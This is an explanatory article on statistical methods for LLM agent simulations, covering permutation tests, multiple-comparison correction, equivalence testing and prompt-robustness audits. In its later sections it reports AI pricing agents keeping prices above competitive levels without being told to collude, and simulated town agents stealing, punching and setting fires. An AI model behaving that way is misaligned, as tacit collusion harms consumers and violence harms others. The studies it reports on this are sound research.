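A permutation test measures how often chance alone would produce a difference between two conditions at least as large as the one observed, while a bootstrap interval estimates the size of the difference. The test keeps false positives at or below the stated rate with any number of runs and without assuming a normal distribution, so it suits simulations with only five or ten runs per condition. However, it requires the runs to be exchangeable, and some common ways of shuffling simulation data violate that assumption.

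### The test on ten runs

In the ten invented runs used for the bootstrap, the cooperation rate averaged 0.86 with persona A and 0.60 with persona B. If the persona had no effect, each run would have turned out the same under the other label. Any other way of labelling five runs A and five runs B would then have been as likely as the actual one. The test goes through all of them:

1. Calculate the observed difference, 0.26.
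2. List every way to label five of the ten runs A and the rest B. There are C(10,5) = 252.
3. Calculate the difference between the averages for each labelling.
4. Find the share of labellings with a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. This share is the two-sided p-value.

The five highest results are 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. Labelling those runs A gives a difference of 0.30. There are four ways to swap one of the runs at 0.8 for one of the two at 0.7, and each gives a difference of 0.26. Five labellings therefore put A ahead by at least 0.26, and swapping A and B in each gives five more that put B ahead by as much, so p = 10/252 = 0.040. Welch's t test gives about 0.02 for the same runs. The permutation p-value is higher mainly because the rates come in steps of 0.1, so several labellings give exactly the same difference as the real one.

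With 30 runs per condition there are about 10¹⁷ labellings, so researchers shuffle the labels at random *B* times and count the *b* shuffles that match or exceed the observed difference:

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

The added 1 counts the actual labelling. Without it, p would be 0 whenever no shuffle reached the observed difference, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that no finite number of shuffles can justify p = 0. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) uses 5,000 shuffles, so its smallest possible p is 1/5,001, or about 0.0002.

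### When labels are exchangeable

Runs are exchangeable if swapping their condition labels would leave the joint distribution of the results unchanged when the condition has no effect. Assigning independent runs to conditions at random guarantees this. If all of condition A is run in March and all of condition B in April, the runs may not be exchangeable, because the provider may have changed the model in between. The switch of model names in the DeepSeek comparison by Zheng and colleagues may break exchangeability in the same way.

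The assumption covers the whole distribution, not only the average. If persona B made runs more variable without changing their average, the labels would not be exchangeable, and a small p-value would not show that the averages differ. The test is most likely to mislead when the smaller group is also more variable.

Copied runs also make the p-value misleading. If each condition consists of five copies of a single run and the two original runs have different results, the test gives p = 0.008, although the researcher has compared only one run with one other.

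### The smallest p-value a test can give

With *n* runs in each condition, there are C(2n,n) ways to label the runs. Swapping every label in the most extreme labelling gives another that is just as extreme, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2 / C(2n,n). This minimum is 2/20, or 0.10, with three runs per condition, 0.029 with four and 0.008 with five.

This limit affects the GovSim results. With the universalization sentence, Llama-3-70B went from zero successes to five in the original five runs per condition, which gives p = 0.008. With the three runs per condition that Curvo and colleagues made, a change from no successes to all successes gives only p = 0.10. GPT-3.5 improved from zero to three successes out of five, which gives p = 0.17, so the original experiment could not distinguish the improvement from chance. With two runs per condition, the smallest possible p-value is 0.33.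 *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) therefore treats comparisons based on two runs as descriptive only.

Unequal groups can produce lower p-values. The main comparison by Zheng and colleagues, with eight runs against five, allows C(13,5) = 1,287 labellings. Swapping every label would create groups of five and eight, which isn't a permitted labelling, so the most extreme labelling need not have an equally extreme partner. In Greenfield, no other labelling was as extreme as the real one, so p = 1/1,287, or 0.0008. In Riverton, five labellings, including the real one, were at least as extreme as the real one, so p = 5/1,287, or 0.0039.

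### Flipping signs within pairs

When two conditions share seeds, the labels can be swapped only within each pair, and each swap reverses the sign of that pair's difference. The paired test goes through all 2ⁿ combinations of signs for *n* differences and counts those whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. *Multiple testing* (2026) traces the method to the statistician Ronald Fisher and describes how he applied it to Charles Darwin's measurements of paired maize plants. Darwin's 15 pairs allow 32,768 combinations.

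Reversing every sign gives an equally extreme result, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value with n pairs is 2 / 2ⁿ. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) proves that the false-positive rate stays at or below the chosen level for any number of pairs. The pairs don't have to be independent, as long as reversing any subset of the signs would leave the joint distribution unchanged if there were no effect.

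| Runs per condition | Smallest p, unpaired | Smallest p, paired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.0002 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |

With five shared seeds, the paired test can't reach a p-value of 0.05, however large the effect. An unpaired test of the same ten runs can, and it may be the better choice when seeds have little influence on the outcome. The researcher has to choose between the two tests before seeing the results.

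Ye used the paired test in the study of agents whose tools stop working. All the branches that grow from one seed count as a single unit, so with 16 seeds the smallest possible p-value is 0.00003. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy at choosing working tools was 0.82 when nothing changed at the branching point, 0.41 when an earlier group of tools became reliable again (p = 0.0006), and 0.38 when a new group became reliable (p = 0.00006).

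Each pair can also come from a different model, as in Zheng and colleagues' comparison of five additional models. Their one-sided p-value of 0.031 would be 0.0625 in a two-sided test, the lowest two-sided value possible with five pairs.

If several pairs depend on one another, the test has to flip their signs together. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents set up software environments, groups its tasks into 14 families and flips the sign of a whole family at a time. Of the 16,384 possible sign combinations, 24 produced a difference that matched or exceeded the one observed between Gemini-3.6-Flash and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, so p = 0.0015. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) also flips all three seeds of a test scenario together.

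The sign test, a simpler related test, counts only how many differences are positive and how many are negative. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) uses it to compare simulated markets seed by seed, and notes that it doesn't directly test whether the average difference is zero. For example, a condition could raise the outcome slightly for most seeds but lower it so much for a few that the average falls.

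A permutation test can have a low minimum p-value but little power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review with eight test cases, describes how an early draft confused the two. The minimum for eight pairs is 0.008, but this is only the test's resolution. With the sign test, five wins and no losses give p = 0.0625, so one version needs at least six wins and no losses to reach significance. To have an 80% chance of that, it needs about an 80% chance of winning each case and must tie the cases it doesn't win.

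### Shuffling agents who interacted

A permutation test should shuffle the condition labels of the units that the researcher assigned to conditions, which in most simulations are whole runs. Shuffling agents between runs treats them as exchangeable when they are not. Suppose a researcher runs Downes and colleagues' rebuilt naming game once under each of two conditions, and all 24 agents in one run settle on M while all 24 in the other settle on Q. Shuffling the 48 agents gives a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. But if both letters are equally likely, the two runs will settle on different letters half the time even when the conditions have no effect. Shuffling the two runs correctly gives p = 1.

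Shuffling labels among agents within a run can be valid if the researcher assigned those labels at random within that run. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) divides the agents in each run into labelled groups and shuffles the group labels to test whether connections form mainly within groups. If the labels had no effect, the same connections would have formed under any other assignment, even though the agents influenced one another. The p-value then applies to that one run. The study combines the runs with Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of their p-values. A low combined p-value shows that the labels mattered in at least one run, but a single extreme run can produce one. The study also uses t tests with one number per run, which are better evidence about what usually happens.

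### Shuffling time steps

Researchers also use permutation tests to find out whether one agent influences another within a run. They shuffle the order of one agent's actions and check whether the link to the other agent's actions weakens. The test is valid only if the time steps are exchangeable, and they aren't if behaviour changes over the run.

Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the test goes wrong. Their agents are not language models but simple programs that learn by trial and error. They begin by choosing at random and explore less as they learn, until exploration levels off near round 7,800 of 12,000. The measure of influence is transfer entropy, the amount that agent Y's current action adds to a prediction of agent X's next action once X's own current action is known:

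T(Y→X) = I(X_{t+1}; Y_t | X_t)

The standard test shuffles Y's actions over the whole run 200 times and reports influence if the real value exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. Papadopoulos and Psannis applied it to agents from separate runs, which had never met, using 2,000 pairs from each of two games. The test should have reported influence in about 5% of pairs. It reported influence in all 2,000 pairs from a public goods game, where players decide whether to contribute to a common pool, and in 1,999 from a congestion game, where the payoff depends on how many agents arrive together.

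The two agents' actions are related because both change with time. Both act at random early in training and more consistently later. Shuffling spreads Y's early actions over the whole run, which removes this shared pattern from every shuffled copy but not from the real data. Giving each agent its own exploration schedule didn't help. Shifting Y's whole series in time instead of shuffling it still produced false positives in 100% and 98.2% of pairs.

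Three remedies did much better:

| Method | Public goods, one learner | Public goods, four learners | Congestion, four learners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop the first 8,000 rounds | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
| Shuffle only within 32 blocks of time | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Shuffle within blocks and also condition the measure on the block | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend shuffling within blocks, because behaviour is nearly constant within each block of 375 rounds. When they added weak links of known strength to the public goods data, this method detected 82.5% of them, compared with 58.0% for conditioning and 48.5% for dropping the early rounds. But no remedy brought false positives down to 5% in the public goods game with four learners. The method also fails when behaviour changes quickly within blocks. On artificial series that fluctuated faster, its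 false-positive rate was 31.75%.

Language-model agents don't follow an exploration schedule, but their behaviour can also drift, for example if both players defect more as the last round approaches. A ten-round game is too short to divide into useful blocks. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by shuffling messages between runs. Its agents sent each other ten numbers before each move in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. To test whether moves depended on the numbers received, the study reassigned each run's whole sequence of messages to another run without changing its order, so any trend over the rounds stayed in the shuffled data.

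A control with random numbers suggests that the method works. When the software supplied the numbers, the test found a link in 3 of 61 repeated-game settings, about the 5% expected by chance. When the agents wrote numbers to communicate, it found a link in 29 of 69. These links don't prove that agents acted on what they read. The second agent writes after seeing the first agent's message, so its numbers may partly reflect a move the first agent already intended to make.

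### Holm's correction for many comparisons

With seven independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 30%. Holm's correction keeps that chance at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on. The first p-value that exceeds its threshold and all later ones count as not significant. The older Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05/*m*, so it never gives more significant results than Holm's and often gives fewer.

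These are the seven comparisons that Zheng and colleagues report for Greenfield, with Holm's thresholds added:

| Comparison | p | Threshold | Survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Briefs and conversation, against briefs only | 0.0008 | 0.0071 | Yes |
| Briefs and conversation, against conversation only | 0.0008 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| Briefs and solo writing, against briefs only | 0.0159 | 0.0100 | No |
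| Conversation only, against neither | 0.0179 | – | No |
| Briefs and conversation, against neither | 0.0303 | – | No |
| Briefs only, against neither | 0.1250 | – | No |
| Briefs and conversation, against briefs and solo writing | 0.1430 | – | No |

The main result remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the effect of solo writing does not. The fourth comparison could not have remained significant, because five runs against three allow only 56 labellings, and its p-value of 0.0179 is the smallest possible. In Riverton, both the main result and the effect of solo writing remain significant. If the correction treats the two scenarios as one set of 14 comparisons, the main result is still significant in both.

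Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the number of runs a study needs. With six paired seeds, the smallest possible p-value is 0.031, which is above the threshold of 0.025 for two comparisons. This limit applies to the simulated town of Regmi and colleagues, where a placebo with six seeds moved two measures consistently. Using too few random shuffles causes the same problem. Papadopoulos and Psannis note that with 200 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, which is above the threshold for 20 comparisons.

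The researcher also has to decide which tests to correct together. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) divides 290 tests into seven families and corrects within each. The smallest p-value in its family of 15 has to be below 0.0033, but in a single family of 290 it would have to be below 0.0002. Such divisions are reasonable if the researcher makes them before seeing the results.

Buscemi and colleagues corrected for the 13 comparisons behind their main claims about behaviour. Their design allows nearly 2,700 pairwise comparisons, so if they chose the 13 after looking at the results, the correction is too lenient.

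### Showing that two conditions are the same

A large p-value doesn't show that a condition has no effect. With three runs in each group, the p-value is at least 0.10 however large the effect is.

To support a claim that two conditions are the same, the researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference below its negative. If both tests are significant at 5%, the conditions are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the two limits.

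Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, used this method in about 4,400 small societies, counting each society as one observation. Agents in groups with arbitrary names divided ten points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. Chen measures favouritism as the difference between the two amounts, and claims no effect only when the amounts are equivalent to within one point.

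Chen doesn't meet this standard in reporting that ten rounds of shared history added "almost nothing" to GPT-4.1-mini's favouritism when the agent lost nothing by giving points away. The estimate is 0.42 points, with a 95% interval from −0.86 to 1.69. The 90% interval reaches about 1.4, so the effect could be larger than the margin. The data from these eight societies don't establish whether there is an effect.

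Showing equivalence often takes more runs than detecting a large difference. With the spread of the ten-run example, five runs per condition give a 90% interval of about ±0.16, which is too wide to establish equivalence within 0.10 even if the two averages were identical. Establishing it would take at least 12 runs per condition, and more if the averages differed at all.

### The objection that runs can be added at will

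A critic can object that significance tests on simulations are uninformative because the p-value can depend mostly on the computing budget. Two different prompts almost never have exactly the same effect, and a researcher who controls the simulator can keep adding runs until even a trivial difference is significant. If runs varied as much as in the ten-run example, about 3,000 runs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in cooperation.

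All 13 comparisons in Buscemi and colleagues' table have the same corrected p-value, 0.0013, because none of the 10,000 shuffles matched any of the observed differences. Those differences range from 14 to 79 percentage points, so readers need the effect sizes and their intervals, as well as the p-values, to tell a modest effect from a very large one.

The objection matters less for most studies of language-model agents, which have three to ten runs per condition because runs are expensive. The usual problem with so few runs is mistaking chance differences for effects, which a permutation test guards against. An effect of exactly zero is also sometimes realistic. For example, agents that never met can't influence each other, so if a test finds influence between them, there is a fault in the analysis.

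Adding runs until the result is significant is a separate problem that effect sizes don't solve. A researcher who tests at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 gets a false positive about 14% of the time. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the number of runs and the main outcome beforehand. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which covers 17 experiments on groups of AI agents, the researchers committed a protocol to the project's repository before each experiment. It contained the sample size, main outcome, comparisons, analysis code and a predicted range for each hypothesis. They chose sample sizes by simulating the experiment with rates from earlier ones, and they dated and explained any later amendment.

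A plan can allow for more runs if it states the conditions in advance. *ERRAND* registered eight seeds for one pair of agents and allowed an extension to eleven for greater precision. The plan should also state whether each test is one-sided or two-sided, since a one-sided p-value can be half the two-sided value. The released code for *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* printed one-sided p-values for tests planned as two-sided, and the paper's table gives the corrected values.

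The smallest difference worth detecting is a sensible basis for choosing the number of runs. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) calculates, for each number of seeds, the smallest skill gap between two models that its games could detect. This minimum depends on how much results vary between seeds and how much the gap varies between opponents. Adding seeds reduces only the error from variation between seeds, so with a fixed pool of eight opponents, a small enough gap in general skill would stay undetectable however many runs the researcher added.

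## Whether a result survives changes in wording and design

Thirty runs of one prompt give little information about other wordings, because all 30 share whatever that one wording contributes. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divides the error in evaluations that use language models among the choices that cause it. For a study of one model that tries *V* wordings with *R* runs of each, the relevant part of the formula is:

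Var(average) = σ²_wording / V + σ²_run / (V × R)

The first variance is between the average results of different wordings, and the second is between runs of the same wording. Extra runs reduce only the second term.

Suppose the cooperation rate has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between wordings and also 20 points between runs of the same wording. With 30 runs of one wording, the estimated cooperation rate for that wording has a standard error of 3.7 points. As an estimate of the average across wordings, the same result has a standard error of 20.3 points, and 300 runs would lower it only to 20.0. Splitting the original 30 runs across ten wordings, with three runs each, would lower it to 7.3.

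In Messing's study, language models judged which of two chatbot answers was better. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. More data had narrowed the intervals around the result for that judge and wording, not around the overall average.

Trying each wording only once causes the opposite problem, because chance differences between runs then look like effects of wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares this to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in psychology. For this reason, *Brittlebench* (2026), which ran each reworded question once, treats its estimate of how much prompts matter as an upper bound.

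Wording sometimes has little effect, explaining under 0.5% of the variance in a safety benchmark that Messing analysed and 2.7% in a multiple-choice test. But another version of the multiple-choice test left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off. Scoring those answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance attributed to wording to 70%, so an apparent effect of wording can come from how answers are scored.

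### Representation-level and design-level changes

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of change in their May position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, which preceded their October study, *Butterfly Effect*. A representation-level change shows an agent the same information in a different form, such as a table instead of a sentence. A design-level change alters part of the simulation itself, such as the agents' goals, memory or group size.

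If a result changes when only the wording changes, researchers have to state the wording as part of their claim. An explanation based on incentives also becomes doubtful, because the incentives stayed the same. Dependence on the simulation's design is often less of a problem and may be the finding. If five agents preserve a fish stock and 20 exhaust it, the researcher has learned that group size can affect the outcome.

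Some changes are hard to classify because they alter both the wording and the task. In the naming game that Downes and colleagues rebuilt, the standard prompt asks the model to act as an outside observer and predict a player's choice. When they addressed the model as the player instead, all 20 runs settled on the letter M, up from 7 of 20, and groups agreed three times faster. Yet agents with no history became slightly less likely to choose M (59% instead of 68%), so a test on isolated agents would have wrongly suggested that the change makes groups less likely to settle on M.

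### Layout, framing and memory in the prisoner's dilemma

In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Ye and colleagues tested a two-column table as well as the prose and bulleted personas, with 30 runs per condition. In the May paper, layout moved cooperation between two agents by 76 points in GPT-5.2, about 77 in Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2. The October study by Ye and colleagues gives each change separately, in percentage points:

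| Change of layout | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prose to list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Prose to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| List to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

The list leaves out "You are" and has a separate line about staying competitive. These changes might have made agents more aggressive, but they can't by themselves explain the drop in GPT-5.2's cooperation, because the table has both and GPT-5.2 still cooperated 97.0% of the time. The effect of structured text also varies by model, since the table gives nearly the same result as prose in GPT-5.2 and nearly the same result as the list in Gemini.

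GPT-5.2 cooperated least against simple programmed opponents when given the table, so a researcher who tested only single agents would have worried about the wrong layout. When the opponent always cooperated, agents given the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents given prose. That is the largest possible gap, so agents given the table must have defected almost every time and agents given prose almost never.

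The prompt may be the reason. The two-agent prompt describes the other agent as a model "with the same prompt framing", whereas the single-agent prompt describes an opponent with a fixed, unknown policy. The wording therefore changes along with the opponent, which weakens the October study's conclusion that interaction itself amplifies or dampens sensitivity.

Ye and colleagues then kept the prose persona and changed how the prompt described the game. Moral language ("cooperate fairly" or "exploit") raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points compared with standard game-theory terms. It had little effect on Claude and DeepSeek. Gemini's cooperation fell by 9.0 points, though the drop was not statistically significant. A third version called cooperation "safer" and defection "riskier". This wording conflicts with the payoffs, since a defector always gets a payoff of at least 1 and a cooperator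 may get 0.

If moral language added 19.3 points, GPT-5.2's cooperation with the standard terms was at most 80.7%. Yet the same prose persona produced 98.2% cooperation in the layout experiment, which also used the standard terms. The study does not discuss this difference of at least 17.5 points, which probably arose because the two experiments describe the rules in different words.

Changing how agents saw past moves had smaller effects. The history appeared as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. The largest statistically significant difference was 6.2 points, in GPT-5.2. Gemini's largest difference was 13.8 points but wasn't significant, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect on Gemini.

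### The echo-chamber study

In the second experiment in the May paper, 100 agents with fixed opinions discuss AI regulation on a social network for 15 rounds. Active agents see recent posts from their neighbours and then post, repost, reply or stay silent. Ye and colleagues measured the share of reposts and replies that stayed within one camp, and assortativity, which corrects that share for how much each camp sends and receives. An assortativity of 0 means random mixing, and 1 means no reposts or replies between camps.

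Starting with more connections between like-minded agents raised GPT-5.2's assortativity from 0.142 to 0.287. Changing which camp held the best-connected positions moved the same-camp share within a range of 0.690 to 0.759 but had no significant effect on assortativity. This change may therefore have mainly affected which camp took part most.

Of three other settings, only the number of posts shown had a significant effect. Showing ten posts instead of five raised assortativity by 0.030 (p = 0.014) and the same-camp share by 0.026 (p = 0.003). The other two changes were raising each agent's chance of being active from 30% to 50% and extending memory from two rounds to four.

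The May paper did not adjust its p-values for multiple comparisons. This hardly matters for a 76-point difference with p below 0.001, but it does for small effects. With Holm's correction across the six tests of these three settings, the result for the same-camp share would remain significant, but the one for assortativity would not.

In October, with Holm's correction, Ye and colleagues got different results for the same model. Activity now raised both measures, while the number of posts affected neither. The estimated effect of extra posts on assortativity fell from 0.030 to 0.001. A new statistical test can't change an average, so the runs or the set-up must have differed. Longer memory again had no significant effect in GPT-5.2, but it increased assortativity in the other three models.

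The October study also tested these agents with their profiles rewritten from a list into prose. The rewording lowered assortativity by 0.194 in GPT-5.2, more than the effect of the starting network in May. In Claude Haiku 4.5, it changed assortativity by only 0.002. The same-camp share fell in GPT-5.2 but rose in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the same rewording can have opposite effects in two models.

### The TRAILS list

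Ye and colleagues organise possible checks in TRAILS, the Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations. It has eight design-level dimensions and five representation-level ones:

| Level | Dimension | Examples of changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Model | Model family, size, sampling temperature |
| Design | Agent specification | Goals, personality, prior beliefs |
| Design | Internal state and reasoning | How agents reflect or update beliefs |
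| Design | Memory and time | Length of memory, summaries, forgetting |
| Design | Interaction rules | Available actions, pairs or groups |
| Design | Interventions | Type, target and timing of moderation |
| Design | Environment | Network, ranking of posts, institutions |
| Design | Population | Number and mix of agents |
| Representation | Format | Prose, list or table |
| Representation | Instruction order | Which instruction comes first, and where |
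| Representation | Wording | Names, labels, synonyms |
| Representation | Context | History as a transcript or a summary |
| Representation | Sequence | Opening message, who speaks first |

The list covers the simulation but not the measurements made on it. Downes and colleagues point out that it also has no entry for how the platform reads replies, retries invalid ones and handles failures. Of the 28 published simulations they reviewed, 93% did not report how often the platform failed to read a reply. A single person coded the papers, so the figure is only a rough guide. Ye and colleagues' game counts unreadable replies as defections, so an audit of persona layout should also compare how often they occur under each layout.

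### The audit card, applied to pricing agents

The Social Simulation Audit Card turns the list into a procedure for checking one claim. A good test case is the claim that AI pricing agents charge more than the competitive price without being told to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profit, but could not message the other.

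The original experiment compared two instructions that differ only in the last lines of the opening paragraph. Both ask for long-run profit. The first repeats that aim, while the second mentions that a lower price can increase sales. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, with 21 runs per instruction.

The card has five steps:

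1. **State the claim and what must stay true.** Here the average price over the last 50 periods must exceed the competitive benchmark, the price at which neither firm would gain in a single period by changing its own price.
2. **Classify each change.** The researcher marks it as design-level or representation-level, and as relevant or irrelevant to the claim. The model is a design-level choice. The closing lines are mostly a matter of wording, and they are relevant because real firms write their own instructions.
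3. **Register the audit.** Before seeing results, the researcher fixes the alternatives, the number of runs and the criterion for success. A reasonable criterion would be an average above the benchmark with both instructions and both models. Since the results are already known, this example can only illustrate the step.
4. **Report the size and uncertainty of each effect.** With GPT-4, average prices exceeded the benchmark under both instructions and were higher under the first. With DeepSeek-V3.1, 76% of runs exceeded it under the first (a Wilson interval of 55% to 89%) and 29% under the second (14% to 50%). The average under the second was below the benchmark.
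5. **Give a verdict.** The card allows four: robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive (the result depends on irrelevant choices) and inconclusive.

The claim holds for both models with the first instruction, but only for GPT-4 with the second. A narrower claim, that the first instruction leads to higher prices than the second, holds for both models. Fish and colleagues report that their main findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

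The card's third step matters because a verdict can depend on the criterion. In May, Ye and colleagues called their echo-chamber claim scope-limited because the same-camp share was below 0.5 in one starting network and above 0.5 in the others. In October, they called a version of the claim inconclusive because the changes they measured did not show whether an echo chamber was present by any specified criterion.

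### Two objections

Ye and colleagues respond to the objection that every empirical method is sensitive to arbitrary choices. They agree, but say that other fields have routine checks for this, such as repeating an analysis under every defensible set of choices. Simulations with language models need their own checks because their prompts can vary in so many ways. This is a good answer, although it doesn't settle how many checks are enough.

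The other objection is cost. Testing the original design and one alternative for each of the 12 dimensions other than the model, changed one at a time, takes 1,560 runs on four models with 30 runs per condition. At the $5 a run that Larooij and Törnberg quote for a modest simulation, this costs $7,800. Testing every combination of the alternatives would take 491,520 runs and cost about $2.5 million.

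Ye and colleagues reply that weaker claims need fewer checks and that researchers should focus on the choices closest to the claimed mechanism. They also recommend testing a meaningful range of alternatives, including several model families before generalising, and listing what was left untested. Choosing what to test by its closeness to the mechanism is risky, though, because few people would have predicted that bullet points could matter more than moral language.

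Messing recommends a small pilot that varies several factors at once to find the important ones. In the safety benchmark, using three wordings and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running every combination cost 120 times as much and added only 5%. Researchers can also spread the same number of runs over more wordings at almost no extra cost.

### When AI agents are the subject

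Ye and colleagues wrote their audit for simulations of people, and they exclude systems built mainly to complete tasks. The list and the five steps work equally well for AI agents, but which changes are relevant can differ. In a proxy study, the layout of a persona should not affect the result, because it represents nothing about the person. But layout is part of a deployed agent's actual prompt, so the 75-point drop is a finding about GPT-5.2. Two companies could give agents built on it nearly the same instructions and get opposite behaviour.

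Fish and colleagues treated sensitivity in this way and also investigated its cause. They reset simulations to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written plans with text about avoiding a price war. Prices rose, which is evidence that such reasoning helps keep them high. Agents given the first instruction also wrote more about avoiding price wars. A regulator who looked only for instructions to collude would find nothing wrong with either instruction.

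Which wordings to test depends on the claim. For a claim about one company's agent, the researcher should use its actual prompt and vary what changes in use, such as customers' requests or later edits to the instructions. A claim about how a model generally behaves needs a sample of the prompts people give it, rather than three layouts written by one research team.

Prompts from games may be especially unrepresentative of agents' work. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) placed models in realistic versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the game of Chicken. Adding explicit payoffs made them choose the self-interested equilibrium 7.7 points more often, averaged over 14 models. When given only the payoffs, they chose it in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. An agent at work seldom receives a table of payoffs, so the realistic stories without payoffs are the better guide to its behaviour.

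Changing a simulation's design can also make its results less sensitive to wording. When Garra added simulated damages that grew with the overcharge, the difference between the two instructions was no longer significant. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Garra's test suggests that changing what agents gain from high prices may work better than looking for a safe wording, though it doesn't prove that the two instructions became equivalent.

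## What a study of one model or one run can show

A simulation in which ten agents live together for two weeks is slow and expensive, so researchers rarely run it 30 times, let alone with ten different wordings. They often describe a single run in detail instead.

A study of one model or one run can show that a behaviour can occur, which refutes the claim that it never does. It can also refute a claim that something is necessary or sufficient for an outcome. If one simulated town dies out without violence and another survives constant violence, then violence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a town to die out.

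A single run can't establish how often a behavior occurs across runs or what caused it, because it doesn't show how much runs vary or how that run would have gone without the supposed cause.

Seeing a behaviour in a single run sets a weak lower limit on how often it occurs. A behaviour that occurs in fewer than 5% of runs would turn up in a single run less than one time in 20, so the 95% lower confidence bound on its rate is 5%. This holds only if the researcher chose the run without knowing what happened in it.

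### When a behaviour never appears

If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance of missing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without the behaviour | It could still occur in up to |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% of runs |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

With about 30 or more runs, the bound is close to 3/*n*. It is one-sided, so it is slightly lower than the upper end of a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval (3.1% instead of 3.8% for 96 runs).

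Counting actions instead of runs makes the upper bound on an agent's crime rate look much tighter than it is. For example, 1,826 actions without a crime seem to put the rate below 0.16% per action. But those actions all belong to one run, and if nobody provoked the agent during it, they don't show how the agent responds to provocation.

### Five simulated towns

The best-known recent case study is *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), from Emergence AI, a New York start-up that develops AI agents. It describes five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents and planned to run for 15 days. Agents need credits to recharge their energy, and they earn credits when other agents vote to reward their work. They die if their energy runs out or if the town votes to remove them. More than 120 tools let them talk, publish, propose laws, vote, punch one another, steal credits and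 set buildings on fire. The prompts and tool descriptions call the last three criminal or illegal.

The roles, rules and starting conditions were the same in every town. One model ran all ten agents in four of the towns, and a mixture of the four models ran the fifth. The crime figures below are from the company's announcement, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, and the rest are from the paper:

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | New constitutional articles |
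| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The Grok town died out in about four days. The GPT-5-mini town lasted less than seven, because its agents neglected the actions that would have kept them alive.

Crime alone may not explain the Grok town's collapse, because the other towns show no simple link between crime and survival. The Gemini town had by far the most crimes and no deaths, while the GPT-5-mini town died out with two crimes. Punches can't kill an agent directly, although theft can take the credits it needs for energy. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that in a follow-up with newer models, the town run by Grok 4.3 also ended on its fourth day, after all ten agents ran out of energy. This second early collapse makes bad luck a less likely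 explanation, but it isn't a rerun of the same condition because the model was different.

Akkil and colleagues state that they ran each configuration several times, and that the numbers varied but each town's overall behaviour was consistent. They report one "representative" run per town, but not how they chose it, how many runs there were or what happened in the others. The released logs cover only the representative runs, so nobody outside the company can check the consistency. A short table of survivors and crimes for every run would have let readers compare the runs. If there were three Claude runs and none had any crime, the upper bound on the share of runs with a crime would fall from 95% to 63%.

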